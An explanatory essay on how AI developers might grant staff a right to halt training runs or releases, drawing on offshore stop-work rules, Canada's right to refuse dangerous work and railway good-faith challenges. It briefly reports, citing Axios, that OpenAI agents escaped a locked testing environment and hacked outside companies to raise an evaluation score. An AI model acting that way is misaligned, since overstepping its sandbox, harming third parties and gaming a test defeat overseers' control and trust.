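# Preventing bad-faith and mistaken safety halts at AI developers without deterring legitimate ones

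## What a halt right is and how it can go wrong

A halt right is a person's authority to stop work on safety grounds without first getting a manager's permission. Companies in oil, gas, chemicals and construction call it stop-work authority. Some people who worry about advanced AI want its developers to adopt something similar, so that an engineer who sees a sign of danger could pause a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or hold back a release.

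A halt right lets people make an expensive decision that they do not pay for. Someone could use it to win an internal dispute, or could honestly misread the evidence. An employer can discourage both with penalties, but a worker deciding whether to halt does not yet know whether she is right, so a penalty for being wrong can deter her even when she is. The chilling effect is the loss of legitimate halts because people fear what will happen to them if they halt. Anyone who designs a halt right has to limit misuse and error while losing as few legitimate halts as possible.

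### The offshore rule

Ken Hurwitz, an energy lawyer at Haynes and Boone, traces stop-work authority to the general workplace-safety laws that many countries passed in the mid-twentieth century. Those laws mostly concerned the safety of workers and the people beside them. Norway gave safety representatives the power to stop work, British regulations gave it to employees themselves, and the Canada Labour Code lets employees refuse a task if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it is dangerous. Offshore stop-work authority also covers dangers to the public and the environment.

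The United States made stop-work authority compulsory for offshore operators after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an explosion destroyed a drilling rig and killed 11 people. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, published the requirement in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's journal of new rules. It is now section 250.1930 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under the rules for operators' safety programmes, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*.

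Under that section, an operator must give "all personnel", including contractors, both the responsibility and the authority to stop work or decline a task when an imminent risk or danger exists. Imminent risk means any condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The definition sets no time limit, so a risk can count as "imminent" even if the harm is not close at hand. Damage to the company's own property does not count. Hurwitz noticed this and guessed that workers may need no encouragement to protect expensive equipment. An AI developer could not copy this list of harms unchanged, because a stolen model or a cyberattack on a stranger's servers might cause enormous harm without causing death, injury or environmental damage.

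Once somebody calls a stop, those who hear it must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must see that the work ends in an orderly and safe way. BSEE explained that the authority covers the specific task that poses the danger, and that whoever uses it should talk with co-workers and supervisors to try to resolve the problem. Work restarts when one designated person, the holder of "ultimate work authority", determines that there is no danger or that it has passed. Everyone aboard must know who that person is at all times, and the operator must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. One commenter on the draft wanted the immediate task supervisor to decide on restarts, but BSEE refused, saying that the person responsible for the safety of the whole facility is better placed to judge.

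Anyone can begin a halt, and one senior person can end it. This largely limits the harm from a bad halt, which lasts about as long as the senior person needs to look into it. However, the senior person can still overrule a worker who is right.

The section provides all this "without fear of reprisal" but does not define the phrase. It has no test of honesty and no penalty for misuse, whereas Canadian law lets an employer discipline a worker for wilful abuse of the right to refuse. It is also not entirely clear about honest mistakes. The authority applies when a danger "exists", and although the definition mentions reasonable expectation, it describes the state of the workplace rather than what the worker believes. Read literally, the section gives no authority to a worker who stops the job because she mistakes a normal pressure reading for a dangerous one. The sensible reading protects her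 anyway, because the authority would be worth very little if only workers who never made mistakes could use it, but she has to trust her employer to read it that way. Since the rule also makes stopping a responsibility, Hurwitz thinks it an open question whether a worker could face legal liability for failing to stop.

### What the silence about misuse is worth

Hurwitz observed that the companies' comments on the 2013 rule's stop-work proposal were brief and dealt with details, and that none raised workplace disruption or misuse by disgruntled employees.

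This is some evidence that misuse is rare offshore. Stop-work programmes existed before the rule did (commenters asked BSEE to keep them voluntary), so at least some of these companies had experience with them, and repeated spiteful stoppages would have given them an argument against the rule. But their silence about misuse is evidence only to the extent that companies with a misuse problem would have spoken up, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would have.

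The comments also give the strongest reason to doubt that a lack of reported misuse means misuse is rare. The Federal Register records that commenters told BSEE stop-work programmes had not functioned as designed in past offshore accidents, because personnel hesitated for fear of reprisal. If workers were too frightened to stop a job that was about to hurt them, there were probably few stoppages of any kind, and so little misuse to report. The same lack of reports would be much more reassuring from a workplace where people halted freely.

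BSEE received 35 sets of comments on a package that also covered audits, training and contractors. It posted them all publicly, not long after a disaster that had killed 11 workers, so a company might well have preferred not to say there that it distrusted its own crews. The company would also have had no figures to offer. Even now, the rule BSEE adopted does not produce a count of bad-faith halts, because it requires a written record of the decision to resume work but no finding about why the person stopped it.

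Hurwitz's observation is also a little too strong. Several commenters asked BSEE to limit the authority to risks that were "significant" as well as imminent, because most offshore operations carry some danger. They were almost certainly worried about too many halts, even if nobody mentioned malice. BSEE rejected the request because it found significance difficult to quantify, and it left operators room to decide which activities and risks their programmes should address.

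### The proposal for AI developers

The idea of applying stop-work authority at AI labs came up in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In March 2023, a member who writes as Raemon published *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, an essay about plans in which a company uses weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe, and pauses if the next step looks too dangerous. He argued that such a plan is hollow unless everyone with power in the company, including engineers, sees being ready to stop as one of their primary jobs. A reader quoted that line in a comment, noted that some industries let any employee stop unsafe work, and wondered whether "something similar in spirit" would be feasible in top AI labs.

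The suggestion is two sentences long and leaves open who could stop what, and for how long. One person who replied called the idea "my dream" and thought it was several steps away from being achievable. A guideline on trustworthy AI from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, also came up in the discussion. Under the guideline, a company should write down in advance which people or roles would shut an application down, what losses the shutdown would cause, and how those compare with the damage from leaving it running. The guideline covers live applications and gives staff no general halt right, but any halt needs the same comparison.

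*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI testing organisation METR, lists AI companies' commitments to halt development or deployment if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company has suitable protections in place. These commitments bind the company but do not by themselves give any engineer the power to stop anything.

### Sincerity and correctness

The ways a halt can go wrong differ in whether the person who called it believed in the hazard and whether there was a hazard that justified stopping.

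| | Hazard real | Hazard not real, or too slight to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| **Person sincere** | Legitimate halt | Mistaken halt |
| **Person not sincere** | Bad-faith halt that happens to be right | Bad-faith halt that is also wrong |

Someone who calls a halt acts in good faith if they sincerely believe in the hazard, even if they are mistaken. A bad-faith halt comes from someone who does not believe in the hazard they claim and has another aim. Having another aim does not by itself make a halt bad-faith. A researcher who dislikes the head of a project and would enjoy seeing the project delayed still acts in good faith if they are truly alarmed by what it has just done.

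Reasonable belief is a stricter standard. It requires a belief that an informed person in the same position could hold on the evidence available at the time. Someone can be sincere and still fall short of it, for example by treating a chatbot's statement that it has escaped as proof without checking the logs. A rule that protects only reasonable belief therefore leaves some honest people unprotected. These will tend to be newcomers and outsiders to the system, who know least about what is normal for it.

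The difficult cases in the table are those where the two answers differ. For example, an engineer might see a huge burst of outbound traffic from a training cluster at night and stop the run, fearing that someone is copying the model out. If the traffic was a backup that nobody had told her about, her belief was sincere and reasonable but wrong. Or a manager who wants a rival team's run stopped might claim that its monitoring software is broken, though he believes it is fine. If technicians then find that the software has missed thousands of the model's actions, his dishonest halt has done some good.

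Whether a halt was correct is therefore a poor guide to whether it was sincere. A company that punishes every wrong halt will punish the engineer and let the manager off. Logs and tests are the evidence for whether the hazard was real, while judging sincerity requires evidence of what the person knew, wrote and stood to gain at the time. No one should decide whether a hazard was real by waiting to see if disaster follows, because a valve with a one-in-fifty chance of bursting is a real hazard even though it usually holds.

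Three invented cases show what trouble at an AI developer might look like.

In a factional halt, someone uses safety as a pretext to win a dispute. For example, two teams want the same computing cluster, and the leader of one halts the other's run on a Friday, citing a gap in the test results that she privately thinks is harmless. When the gap is examined on Monday, the other team has already missed its deadline and her team has the cluster.

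A halt can coincide with a leak. For example, an evaluator might stop a release because the model gave dangerous help with a biology question, then leak the confidential test report to a newspaper that same evening. He may have sincerely believed his objection. If the company fires him for the leak, his colleagues can't be sure that he wasn't fired for the halt. If the company does nothing, the next person who plans to leak has a reason to call a halt first.

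A nuisance stop is one of a series of halts called on trivial grounds or on grounds already examined and rejected. Suppose a researcher halts a run whenever the model's score on a deception test rises by a point, even though reviewers have twice shown that changes of that size are noise, and this is his fifth halt of the month. He might be completely sincere, which makes this a different problem from the other two. Repeated halts like these waste hours and also lead people to stop taking halts seriously. Another comment on Raemon's essay describes something similar in biology labs, where staff who find the safety rules too strict for the actual danger attribute them to somebody trying to avoid blame.

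### When a halt pays

How sure should someone be before stopping the work? Usually much less sure than intuition suggests, and a little algebra shows why.

Let *c* be the cost of a halt and *L* the loss that it would avert if the danger is real. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, on the evidence available at the time. Halting costs *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* times *L*. The halt pays when the second figure is larger:

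*pL > c*, which is the same as *p > c/L*.

Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that each cost $3 an hour. An idle hour then costs $150,000, and a 24-hour halt costs $3.6 million. If the danger, were it real, would cause a loss of $1 billion, then *c/L* is 0.0036, and the halt is worth its cost whenever *p* exceeds 0.36%, or about 1 in 278.

An organisation that halted exactly at that threshold would find nothing wrong 277 times out of 278, and it would still have been right to halt each time. A long record of stops that turned up nothing therefore does not prove abuse, or even poor judgement. Longer stops need a higher probability of a real problem to justify them. In the same example, a one-hour stop costs $150,000 and is justified if that probability is above 0.015%, while a week-long stop costs $25.2 million and needs a probability above 2.5%.

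The employee faces different stakes. She does not pay the $3.6 million, and most of the billion-dollar loss would fall on other people. What she has at risk is her standing, her bonus and perhaps her job. Say that she loses *D* if she halts and turns out to be wrong, gains *R* if she turns out to be right, and gets nothing either way if she keeps quiet. If she considers only her own interest, she halts when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

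*pR > (1 − p)D*, which is the same as *p > D/(D + R)*.

Her threshold is 50% when *D* equals *R*, and 90% when being wrong would hurt her nine times as much as being right would help.

In this model, the chilling effect is the gap between the two thresholds, 0.36% and 50%. Suppose the employee puts the chance of disaster at 10%. Carrying on then has an expected cost of $100 million, against $3.6 million for the halt, but she says nothing because 10% is below her own threshold of 50%. Most employees care about more than themselves, which narrows the gap in practice, though fear of reprisal still held back the offshore workers who hesitated, even with their own safety at stake.

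An obvious remedy is to reduce *D*, but if *D* is zero and *R* is a large bonus, the employee gains by halting whenever there is any chance that the halt will prove correct. If both are close to zero, she has little personal stake in the outcome and can decide by judging whether the danger justifies the cost of halting. That is an argument for good-faith immunity, a rule that nobody is punished for a sincere halt, even a mistaken one. It also suggests keeping rewards small for halts that prove correct.

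In the model, a bad-faith halter gets a private benefit, *B*, from the stoppage itself, such as the cluster in the factional case. His threshold is *(D − B)/(D + R)*. If *B* is at least as large as *D*, the threshold is zero or negative, and he will halt over a danger he knows is imaginary. The employer could raise *D* until it exceeds *B*, but if *D* applies to everyone who turns out to be wrong, each increase also raises the honest employee's threshold.

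Penalizing dishonesty instead of error helps a great deal. The honest employee then has to fear only that a review will wrongly find that she lied. If *e* is the probability of that when her halt proves mistaken, her threshold becomes *eD/(eD + R)*. With *D* equal to *R*, an *e* of 10% lowers the threshold from 50% to about 9%, and an *e* of 1% lowers it to about 1%, which is at least near 0.36%. The threshold therefore depends a good deal on how much proof reviewers need to find bad faith. Requiring strong proof lowers *e* but also lets more liars escape.

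### Where the arithmetic gives out

An oil company can estimate *p* from decades of blowouts and near misses, but an AI developer that sees a model behave in a new way may have no earlier cases to count. Two competent engineers' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred without either making an identifiable error. Mistaken halts become more likely when many people hold the right, because the most alarmed person decides. Suppose 200 engineers look at the same harmless anomaly and each has, independently, a 1% chance of overrating it enough to call a halt. The chance that at least one calls a halt is 87%. Giving everybody a halt right will therefore produce many mistaken halts even if every holder is careful, which is a good reason to make the first stop short and to have someone examine the claim quickly.

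*L* is just as open to dispute. If the possible loss is $100 million instead of $1 billion, the threshold for the 24-hour halt rises to 3.6%; if it is $10 billion, the threshold drops to 0.036%. People also disagree about whose losses to count. If only $50 million of the $1 billion would fall on the developer, a developer that counts only its own losses will require a probability above 7.2% to halt, twenty times what the public would require. The risk to outsiders is already real. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training.

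A halt can itself do harm. Holding back a release that contains a security fix leaves the flawed version in use. Longer halts mostly damage the organisation. Raemon warns that during an indefinite pause managers must either leave teams idle or find them other work, that people who fear layoffs will oppose preparing for a pause at all, and that researchers who disagree can quit and continue their work elsewhere. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* adds that if the researchers who build the most capable systems leave for labs that have not paused, they may push those labs further into dangerous territory. Companies face a similar problem, which Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the labs might prefer a common slowdown but each has reason to keep going by itself. Most of these concerns apply to pauses of weeks or months, and a one-day halt seems unlikely to make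 anyone resign.

The formula can account for some of this. Let *h* be the harm that the halt does beyond its direct cost, and let *f* be the fraction of the danger that it removes, since a danger may return on restart or appear at a rival. The halt is then worthwhile when *p* exceeds *(c + h)/(fL)*. With *h* at $20 million and *f* at one half, the threshold in the example rises from 0.36% to 4.7%. This thirteenfold increase would rule out many halts, but the threshold is still far below 50%. *h* would have to reach about $246 million before the company had reason to be as reluctant to halt as its frightened employee.

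## Canada's right to refuse dangerous work and its penalty for wilful abuse

Under Part II of the *Canada Labour Code* (1985), an employer may punish a worker for refusing work as dangerous only if the worker wilfully abused the right to refuse, and only after all investigations and appeals about the alleged danger have ended. Part II applies to ports, railways, airlines and other federally regulated industries.

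The right is narrower than offshore stop-work authority. An employee may refuse her own task but can't order anyone else to stop theirs. The danger must also threaten her or another employee, so danger to the public isn't grounds for refusal.

### From refusal to appeal

Suppose an airport baggage handler thinks the brakes on her loading vehicle are failing. Section 128 lets her refuse to drive it if, while at work, she has "reasonable cause to believe" that driving it is a danger to herself or another employee, even if she turns out to be wrong. Employment and Social Development Canada's guide *Right to refuse dangerous work* gives the legal definition of danger, which covers anything at work that could reasonably be expected to pose an "imminent or serious threat" to someone's life or health before anyone can correct it.

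An employee who refuses work as dangerous must report the refusal to her employer without delay. If her union's collective agreement has its own procedure for such disputes, she must also choose between that procedure and the one in the Canada Labour Code, and she can't switch later unless the employer agrees. The employer must investigate immediately, in her presence, and write a report. If the employer agrees that there is a danger, it must act at once to protect employees.

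If the employer doesn't agree, the employee can keep refusing and reports this to the employer and the workplace's health and safety committee. Two committee members, one representing employees and one representing the employer, then investigate with her present and send the employer a written report. The employer may give them more information and ask them to reconsider, but the members decide whether to revise the report. The employer then decides whether a danger exists. If the employer finds no danger and she still disagrees, the employer must immediately inform the government's Head of Compliance and Enforcement and send the reports.

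The Head must investigate unless another legal procedure suits the matter better, the matter is "trivial, frivolous or vexatious", or the continued refusal is in bad faith. These grounds were still in the text in June 2026. The employee loses the right to keep refusing once she learns that the Head has declined to investigate. According to the guide, she has 30 days to ask the Federal Court to review that decision.

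A Head who investigates must check for earlier investigations of substantially the same issue at the same employer, and may rely on their findings. This is a sensible way to handle nuisance stops. If employees repeatedly refuse work over the same brakes, the Head need not order a full inspection each time, but can still order one if something about the brakes has changed.

If the Head finds a danger, the Head orders the employer to deal with it, and the employee can keep refusing until the employer complies. If the Head finds none, her right to refuse ends. She then has ten days to appeal to the Canada Industrial Relations Board, a labour tribunal that can overturn the decision. The Government of Canada requires the Board to inquire "in a summary way and without delay", but she can't stay off the vehicle while she waits for the result.

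### Exceptions, pay and replacements

An employee may not refuse work if her refusal would put another person's life, health or safety directly in danger, or if the danger is a normal condition of her job. An airport firefighter, for example, presumably can't refuse just because fighting fires is dangerous. On a ship or aircraft in operation, an employee who sees a danger must tell the person in charge, who decides whether she can stop. If that person says no, she must keep working until the ship is next secured at a Canadian wharf or the aircraft reaches its first Canadian destination. These exceptions deal with halts that could themselves hurt someone.

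Unless a collective agreement provides otherwise, employees affected by the stoppage keep their pay until work resumes or their shift ends, whichever comes first. The employer must also pay employees on the next shift unless it gives them at least an hour's notice not to come in. It may assign other reasonable work to the employees it is paying. Paying co-workers matters because a worker might hesitate to refuse dangerous work if her crew would lose a day's wages and blame her for it.

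The employer can reclaim these wages if, after the refuser has exhausted every avenue of redress, it turns out that she refused "knowing that no circumstances existed that would warrant it". Read literally, this might let the employer reclaim wages from innocent co-workers too, though it is clearly aimed at the employee who lied.

According to Employment and Social Development Canada's guide, the employer can't give the refused task to somebody else during the internal investigations. Once the case has gone to the government, the employer may assign another qualified employee if it tells the replacement about the refusal and the reasons for it, and has reasonable grounds to think that the replacement will be safe. A refusal can therefore stop a task completely for a short time, but after that the employer may lose only one person's work on it. This limits both the disruption from a mistaken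 refusal and what a dishonest refuser can gain by holding out.

### The conditions for punishing abuse

Section 147 forbids employers to dismiss, suspend, lay off, demote or financially penalise an employee for acting in accordance with Part II, or to threaten her with discipline for it. Breaking this rule is an offence punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to two years in prison, but any prosecution requires the labour minister's consent.

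Parliament added section 147.1 in 2000. In the version that the Government of Canada published in June 2026, it lets an employer discipline an employee who the employer "can demonstrate has wilfully abused" the right to refuse, but only after she has exhausted all investigations and appeals. If she asks for written reasons, the employer must supply them within 15 working days. Each of these conditions helps protect an employee who is honestly mistaken, such as a baggage handler who refuses work over brakes that turn out to be fine.

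A mistaken refusal isn't enough to count as abuse, because the abuse has to be wilful. It is less clear whether the law protects an employee who sincerely believes there is a danger but has no reasonable cause to. Section 147 protects people who act in accordance with Part II, and Part II requires reasonable cause, so an employer could argue that she was not protected. On the other hand, there would be little point in requiring proof of wilful abuse if employers could punish every unreasonable refusal without it. Protecting her seems to fit the purpose of the law better, but she could not be certain of that protection.

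The employer also has to wait before punishing a worker, and early findings of "no danger" are sometimes wrong. In *Jordan v. Neptune Bulk Terminals (Canada) Ltd*, federal appeals officer Jean-Pierre Aubre (2019) mentions an earlier port case in which a colleague overturned such a finding after seeing photographs of the equipment in poor condition and learning that it was in an accident three days after the refusal. If the employer had been free to act on the first finding, it could have punished a worker whose refusal was justified.

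Occupational Health and Safety Tribunal Canada's *2012 OHSTC 36* (2012) describes a milder example. In December 2011 an inspector found that a ship's crane was safe if its operator moved the lever gradually. About two months later the crane had the same problem the refusing employee had reported, and the ship's management decided to change a hydraulic filter. This doesn't prove that the crane was dangerous in December, but the employee had evidently not invented the fault.

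The employer must prove wilful abuse, whereas Australian law on industrial action puts the burden of proof on the worker. If the evidence leaves real doubt about whether the baggage handler lied, the employer can't discipline her for abuse. In the earlier model, this lowers *e*, the chance that a review wrongly finds that she lied.

Written reasons are a smaller protection, but they help a disciplined employee defend herself. She has 90 days after the discipline to complain to the Board, so if she asks for the reasons promptly, she will normally have them before she files. They also make it harder for the employer to give a different explanation at the hearing.

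Long before the recent litigation, the Canada Industrial Relations Board (2004) set out these rules in the case of a rail employee who refused to work without an accurate list of the order of the rail cars. In another case, the employer told the Board that the right to refuse had come up only after the employee had been disciplined. The Board restated that investigation and appeals come before discipline for abuse (Canada Industrial Relations Board, 2005).

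### The Habus case

North Shore News' *Federal appeals court backs B.C. longshoreman who refused unsafe work* describes the case of Nenad Habus, a first aid attendant at Pacific Coast Terminals in Port Moody, British Columbia. Regulations required him to stay close to the first aid room and barred the terminal from giving him duties that would stop him from reaching a casualty promptly. On 6 December 2022, he raised a safety concern about the location of two pallets of lubricants, and his superiors told him to move them with a forklift. He refused, telling both the foreman and his manager that the job would take him too far from the first aid room.

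The next day managers asked Habus to complete a government form for registering a refusal. He looked at it briefly and declined. The terminal then told him that he could no longer work there. The employers' association proposed a meeting as part of its investigation, but neither he nor his union agreed to one. On 22 December the association suspended him from all work for three days and barred him from dispatch to the terminal for a year.

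Habus complained of a reprisal, and the Board ruled for him in 2024. In such cases, the Board considers whether the employer imposed or threatened discipline, whether the employee had validly used his rights under Part II, and whether the two were connected. Once the employee has shown a valid refusal, the employer must prove there was no connection. The Board found that the Code required Habus to report the circumstances promptly, which he did orally on the first day, but did not require him to fill in a form or attend a meeting. It cancelled the three-day suspension, ordered compensation for lost wages and benefits, and left open his claim over the year-long ban.

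Justice J.B. Laskin (2025), writing for a unanimous Federal Court of Appeal, refused the employers' request to set the ruling aside. He noted that section 128 lets an investigation go ahead if the employee "chooses not to be present", and that the form belonged to a later stage, when a case goes to the Head. He also found that section 147.1 did not justify the discipline, because the Board had found a "clear and direct nexus" between the refusal and the discipline, and the employers had imposed it while the process was still under way.

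The court asked only whether the Board's decision was reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet than being correct. It also declined to consider the employers' argument that a different section requires employees to cooperate on safety matters, because the employers had not raised it before the Board. Another employer might raise it there and succeed. The ruling therefore supports delaying discipline more strongly than it supports letting a refuser ignore the investigation.

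An employer can punish threats made during a refusal straight away, but it has to wait before punishing someone for the refusal itself or for how he took part in the process. Laskin contrasted the case with that of Sousa-Dias, a border agency employee who behaved in an intimidating and aggressive way at a meeting about his refusal. The court had upheld discipline for that behaviour because it did not depend on how he came to be at the meeting.

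Habus refused work in December 2022, and the court ruled in his favour in August 2025, more than two and a half years later. A worker who hears about the case may still not want to go through the same process.

### The gangway refusals

Patrick Jordan, an operations foreman at Neptune Bulk Terminals in North Vancouver, refused to work in February 2018 because of the way the terminal attached gangways to ships. One end of each gangway stood on the dock and the other rested on the ship's handrails, with a hook underneath to stop it slipping off. OHS Insider's trade report *OHS Case Alert* said that Jordan had abused his rights in order to advance a "political agenda", and that the tribunal had found a "hidden agenda". In the decision itself, Aubre was more careful.

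Most of the evidence about motive came from Jordan. He was a union representative on the health and safety committee, which had been discussing the gangways for 18 months without resolving the problem. He had decided to take a stand at a union meeting the evening before, and he refused before his shift began. He had not seen the first ship or watched anyone install its gangway. When a government official ruled that it was no danger, Jordan refused again over a second ship, which he had never seen either. He acted on his belief that the regulations required a gangway to rest on a bulwark, the solid extension of a ship's side above the deck. He later accepted that he had misunderstood them.

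Aubre called this a "questionable motivation" but put it aside, because he had to decide whether Jordan had been in danger that day. Following earlier rulings, he treated a threat as imminent if it was likely to cause injury within minutes or hours, and as serious if it was likely to cause severe harm within days, months or sometimes years. Jordan had dealt with more than 2,400 ships in his time at the terminal and accepted that no gangway had ever fallen off one. An expert in ship design calculated that a single handrail post could hold almost ten times the load. Two handrails had collapsed under gangways in recent years, but nobody supplied details, so Aubre gave the collapses little weight. In September 2019 he confirmed that Jordan had not been in danger.

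He was not asked to decide whether there had been wilful abuse and made no finding on it, and his decision mentions no discipline. The refusal form listed "engineering planning in progress" as a corrective measure, so the refusals may have got Jordan some of the attention he wanted. But Jordan said the terminal was still using the same method at the time of the hearing.

This is a poor example of bad faith. Jordan's agenda was to make the gangways safer, and he had announced it at a union meeting. He said that committee members from both sides had agreed that the practice was unsafe, and even OHS Insider accepted that he believed this. But he had no particular reason to think that these two gangways would fail. He was mistaken, and perhaps unreasonable, but the evidence doesn't show that he was lying about the hazard.

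The fairer criticism is that he used an emergency measure to force a decision about a long-running problem. Aubre agreed that refusals are meant for emergencies, but he also adopted an earlier ruling that an employee need not try other channels first. An employer that treated impatience with a slow committee as proof of bad faith would be punishing employees for its own committee's delay.

An arbitrator made a much clearer finding in a hospital case outside the federal Code, ruling that a plumber's work refusal was a "reckless claim" meant to pressure the hospital. OHS Insider's *Work Refusal Made in Bad Faith Justified Discipline But Not Termination* reports that the plumber had quarrelled with a co-worker and gone on stress leave. He wanted to come back immediately, and filed the refusal when the hospital delayed his return. The hospital fired him, but the arbitrator found that the refusal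 justified discipline but not dismissal.

### What the refusal figures can show

In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a website of parliamentary records, a federal official told a House of Commons committee that more than 80% of decisions on refusals were findings of no danger. The official rightly added that this did not mean that the refusals "were deemed illegitimate". A finding of no danger is a judgment about the workplace and does not establish whether the employee was honest.

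The percentage also leaves out every case that ended before the government became involved. Suppose 100 employees refuse work and their employers agree there is a danger in 60 cases. The government investigates the other 40 and finds no danger in 33, or 82.5%, even though 67 of the 100 employees were right. The percentage can also understate how often employees are mistaken, since some accept their employer's explanation and go back to work. We can't tell from the percentage which effect is larger.

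A fault can also be real without being a "danger" in the legal sense. Victor Lambe, a warehouse supervisor at a trucking company, refused to work in September 2018 because he thought the plates at its loading dock were unsafe. Bellavigna-Ladoux (2019), in *2019 OHSTC 17*, upheld the finding that there was no danger. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario trucking company employee’s work refusal stalls*, the plates were faulty but could not spring up high or fast enough to hurt anyone. Lambe's refusal counts as a failure, although he had found something that needed repair.

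Workers can be using good judgement even if most of their refusals turn out to involve no real danger. If one refusal in five involves a real danger, then *p* is 20%, and by the earlier formula stopping is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than five times the loss from stopping. A crushed hand or a death is easily more than five times as bad as a few hours of lost work.

Some refusals are surely abusive. In testimony also published on openparliament.ca, a health and safety professional with about 25 years' experience said that at least half of the refusals he dealt with were frivolous and "about things other than safety". He said that both parties abused the process in times of tension, and that he had seen many more refusals before his industry had an eight-year collective agreement. This is one man's estimate from one industry, and he doesn't seem to have separated dishonest refusals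 from those, like Jordan's, that raise a real concern through the wrong process. The link with labour disputes is still plausible, and a company should probably expect more bad-faith halts when its staff are already in conflict with management.

The right to refuse may also protect employees too little. Harcourt and Harcourt (2000), in *When Can an Employee Refuse Unsafe Work and Expect to Be Protected*, examined 272 decisions by Canadian arbitrators and labour boards about employees disciplined for refusing unsafe work. They found the right "very restricted". Employees escaped discipline only if they met many strict requirements, which seemed to rest on the idea that safety was management's business and that efficient production required obedience.

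Every case in that sample had already led to discipline and a formal dispute, so the study can't show how often employers punish refusers or how many refusers are honest. Gereluk (2001) objected in the subtitle of *Grievance Arbitration*, a published comment on the study, that arbitration was "not the venue for health and safety appeals". The study appeared the year Parliament added section 147.1, so most or all of its cases must predate the change. The Board's generous reading of Habus's rights suggests that the law has since become more favourable to refusers, though a single case can't establish that.

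### The employers' objection to waiting

In the Habus case, the employers argued that the Board's approach would "create a statutory right to engage in misconduct" until every investigation and appeal was over. Their concern about the delay was reasonable. Jordan refused on 8 February 2018 and Aubre ruled on 25 September 2019, so a terminal that wanted to discipline him for abuse would have had to wait more than 19 months. In that time, witnesses forget things, people change jobs, and colleagues see somebody apparently getting away with abuse.

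Laskin replied that an employee who refuses work in bad faith, or deliberately obstructs the process, still faces discipline once the process ends. Until then, the employee can't block the investigation by staying away. The Head can also decline to investigate a refusal made in bad faith, which ends the employee's right to keep refusing.

In the gangway case, the government official ruled on both of Jordan's refusals on the day he made them, and his right to refuse ended with those rulings. The 19 months delayed any punishment but did not prolong the stoppage. Another refusal that grew out of an old dispute ended almost as fast. Aubre (2007), in *Decision 07-038(A) Canada Labour Code Part II Occupational Health and Safety*, describes how Dominique Tremblay, a customer service representative at Air Canada, refused to work because of rumours among his colleagues and a grievance from 2003. Two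 days later, government officers met the parties for no more than two hours and ruled that there was no danger.

In the earlier model, delay weakens the penalty, *D*, because a punishment 19 months away deters less than one next week. Canadian law partly makes up for this by reducing *B*, what a bad-faith refuser gains from the stoppage. The refuser can't hold up the work for long once an official has ruled, the employer may be able to use a replacement even sooner, and the refuser may have to repay wages.

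This works less well against someone who needs only a short stop. The team leader in the earlier example, who halted a rival's training run on a Friday, had what she wanted by Monday. The Canadian procedure would not necessarily have stopped her, because an employer can't declare a refusal frivolous on its own. Both the employer and the committee have to finish investigating before the Head can dismiss the matter, whereas American railways have a quicker review. Punishing her on the Friday would be faster, but nobody would have examined the gap in the tests by then, so her employer couldn't tell her from an honest colleague who had found a real one.

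## Good-faith challenges on American railways

An American railway worker who believes that an order would break a safety rule can refuse it while a second manager decides whether she is right. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, calls this a good-faith challenge. Railways try to settle the dispute within minutes, before anyone has to judge the worker's honesty.

Three sections of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations create the right to make a good-faith challenge. Section 214.311 covers track workers, who repair the line and could be killed by a passing train. Section 214.503 covers people who operate track-maintenance machines, and section 218.97 covers crews who move cars and set switches. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing Outdated Railroad Workplace Safety Requirements and Making Other Improvements* (2026) removed several requirements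 for track workers but did not change sections 214.311 and 214.503.

### What a worker can challenge

Under section 214.311, an employer must guarantee each track worker an "absolute right to challenge in good faith" whether the protection against trains at a site complies with the railway's rules. The worker may stay off the track until the dispute is resolved. For example, if the rules require a lookout who only watches for trains, and a worker sees the lookout also unloading tools, she can leave the track and challenge the arrangement.

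Machine operators have a broader right. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good-faith challenges; procedures for notification*, they can also refuse a machine that "has a condition that inhibits its safe operation", so they can object to a fault that no rule mentions. The same section requires each employer to write down the steps for investigating each challenge, along with the title and location of its designated official.

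Good faith depends mostly on the worker's sincerity. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track and Structures Compliance Manual* (2026), which guides the agency's inspectors but isn't law, explains that a track worker must have "honest concerns" about whether the procedures meet the rules, and must be able to state them. Unlike Canadian law, the manual does not require her to have reasonable cause.

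Requiring workers to explain a concern makes it harder to invent one, because a supervisor can check a specific claim about a lookout. The requirement could also hinder a newcomer who senses that something is wrong but can't say what. She can still protect herself by staying off the track, which the manual allows when a worker is unsure about it. But she can't start the dispute resolution process until she can explain her concern.

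In its explanation of section 218.97, the Federal Railroad Administration (2008) gave examples of bad faith. If several experienced workers in one yard each made a challenge but none could describe a real dispute, that would be a disguised work slowdown. A worker who kept making similar challenges without merit would be a "cause for concern", but the agency wanted railways to look at each incident, because the worker might just be badly trained. The agency said that misreading a rule is "certainly not" bad faith, and that it would have serious concerns about a railway that punished someone merely for being wrong.

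### From the challenge to the final decision

Section 218.97 has the most detailed procedure of the three. The agency thought that train and yard crews worked under a stricter chain of command than track workers, and that their supervisors might be less willing to accept a challenge.

Suppose a yardmaster in a hurry orders a conductor to have cars pushed down a track that nobody has checked. Railway workers call this shoving blind. Under the procedure the Federal Railroad Administration adopted in 2008, a conductor who believes the order breaks the rules must tell the yardmaster. The yardmaster can't make her carry it out while the challenge is open, though he can give her unrelated work.

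The agency expected the people involved to resolve most challenges by talking. The yardmaster might accept the conductor's method, the conductor might accept the yardmaster's explanation, or they might agree on another method. If the conductor has suggested a safe method that complies with the rules, the yardmaster should defer to it and leave the argument about the correct reading of the rules for later. This seems sensible, since checking the track may well take less time than arguing about whether to check it.

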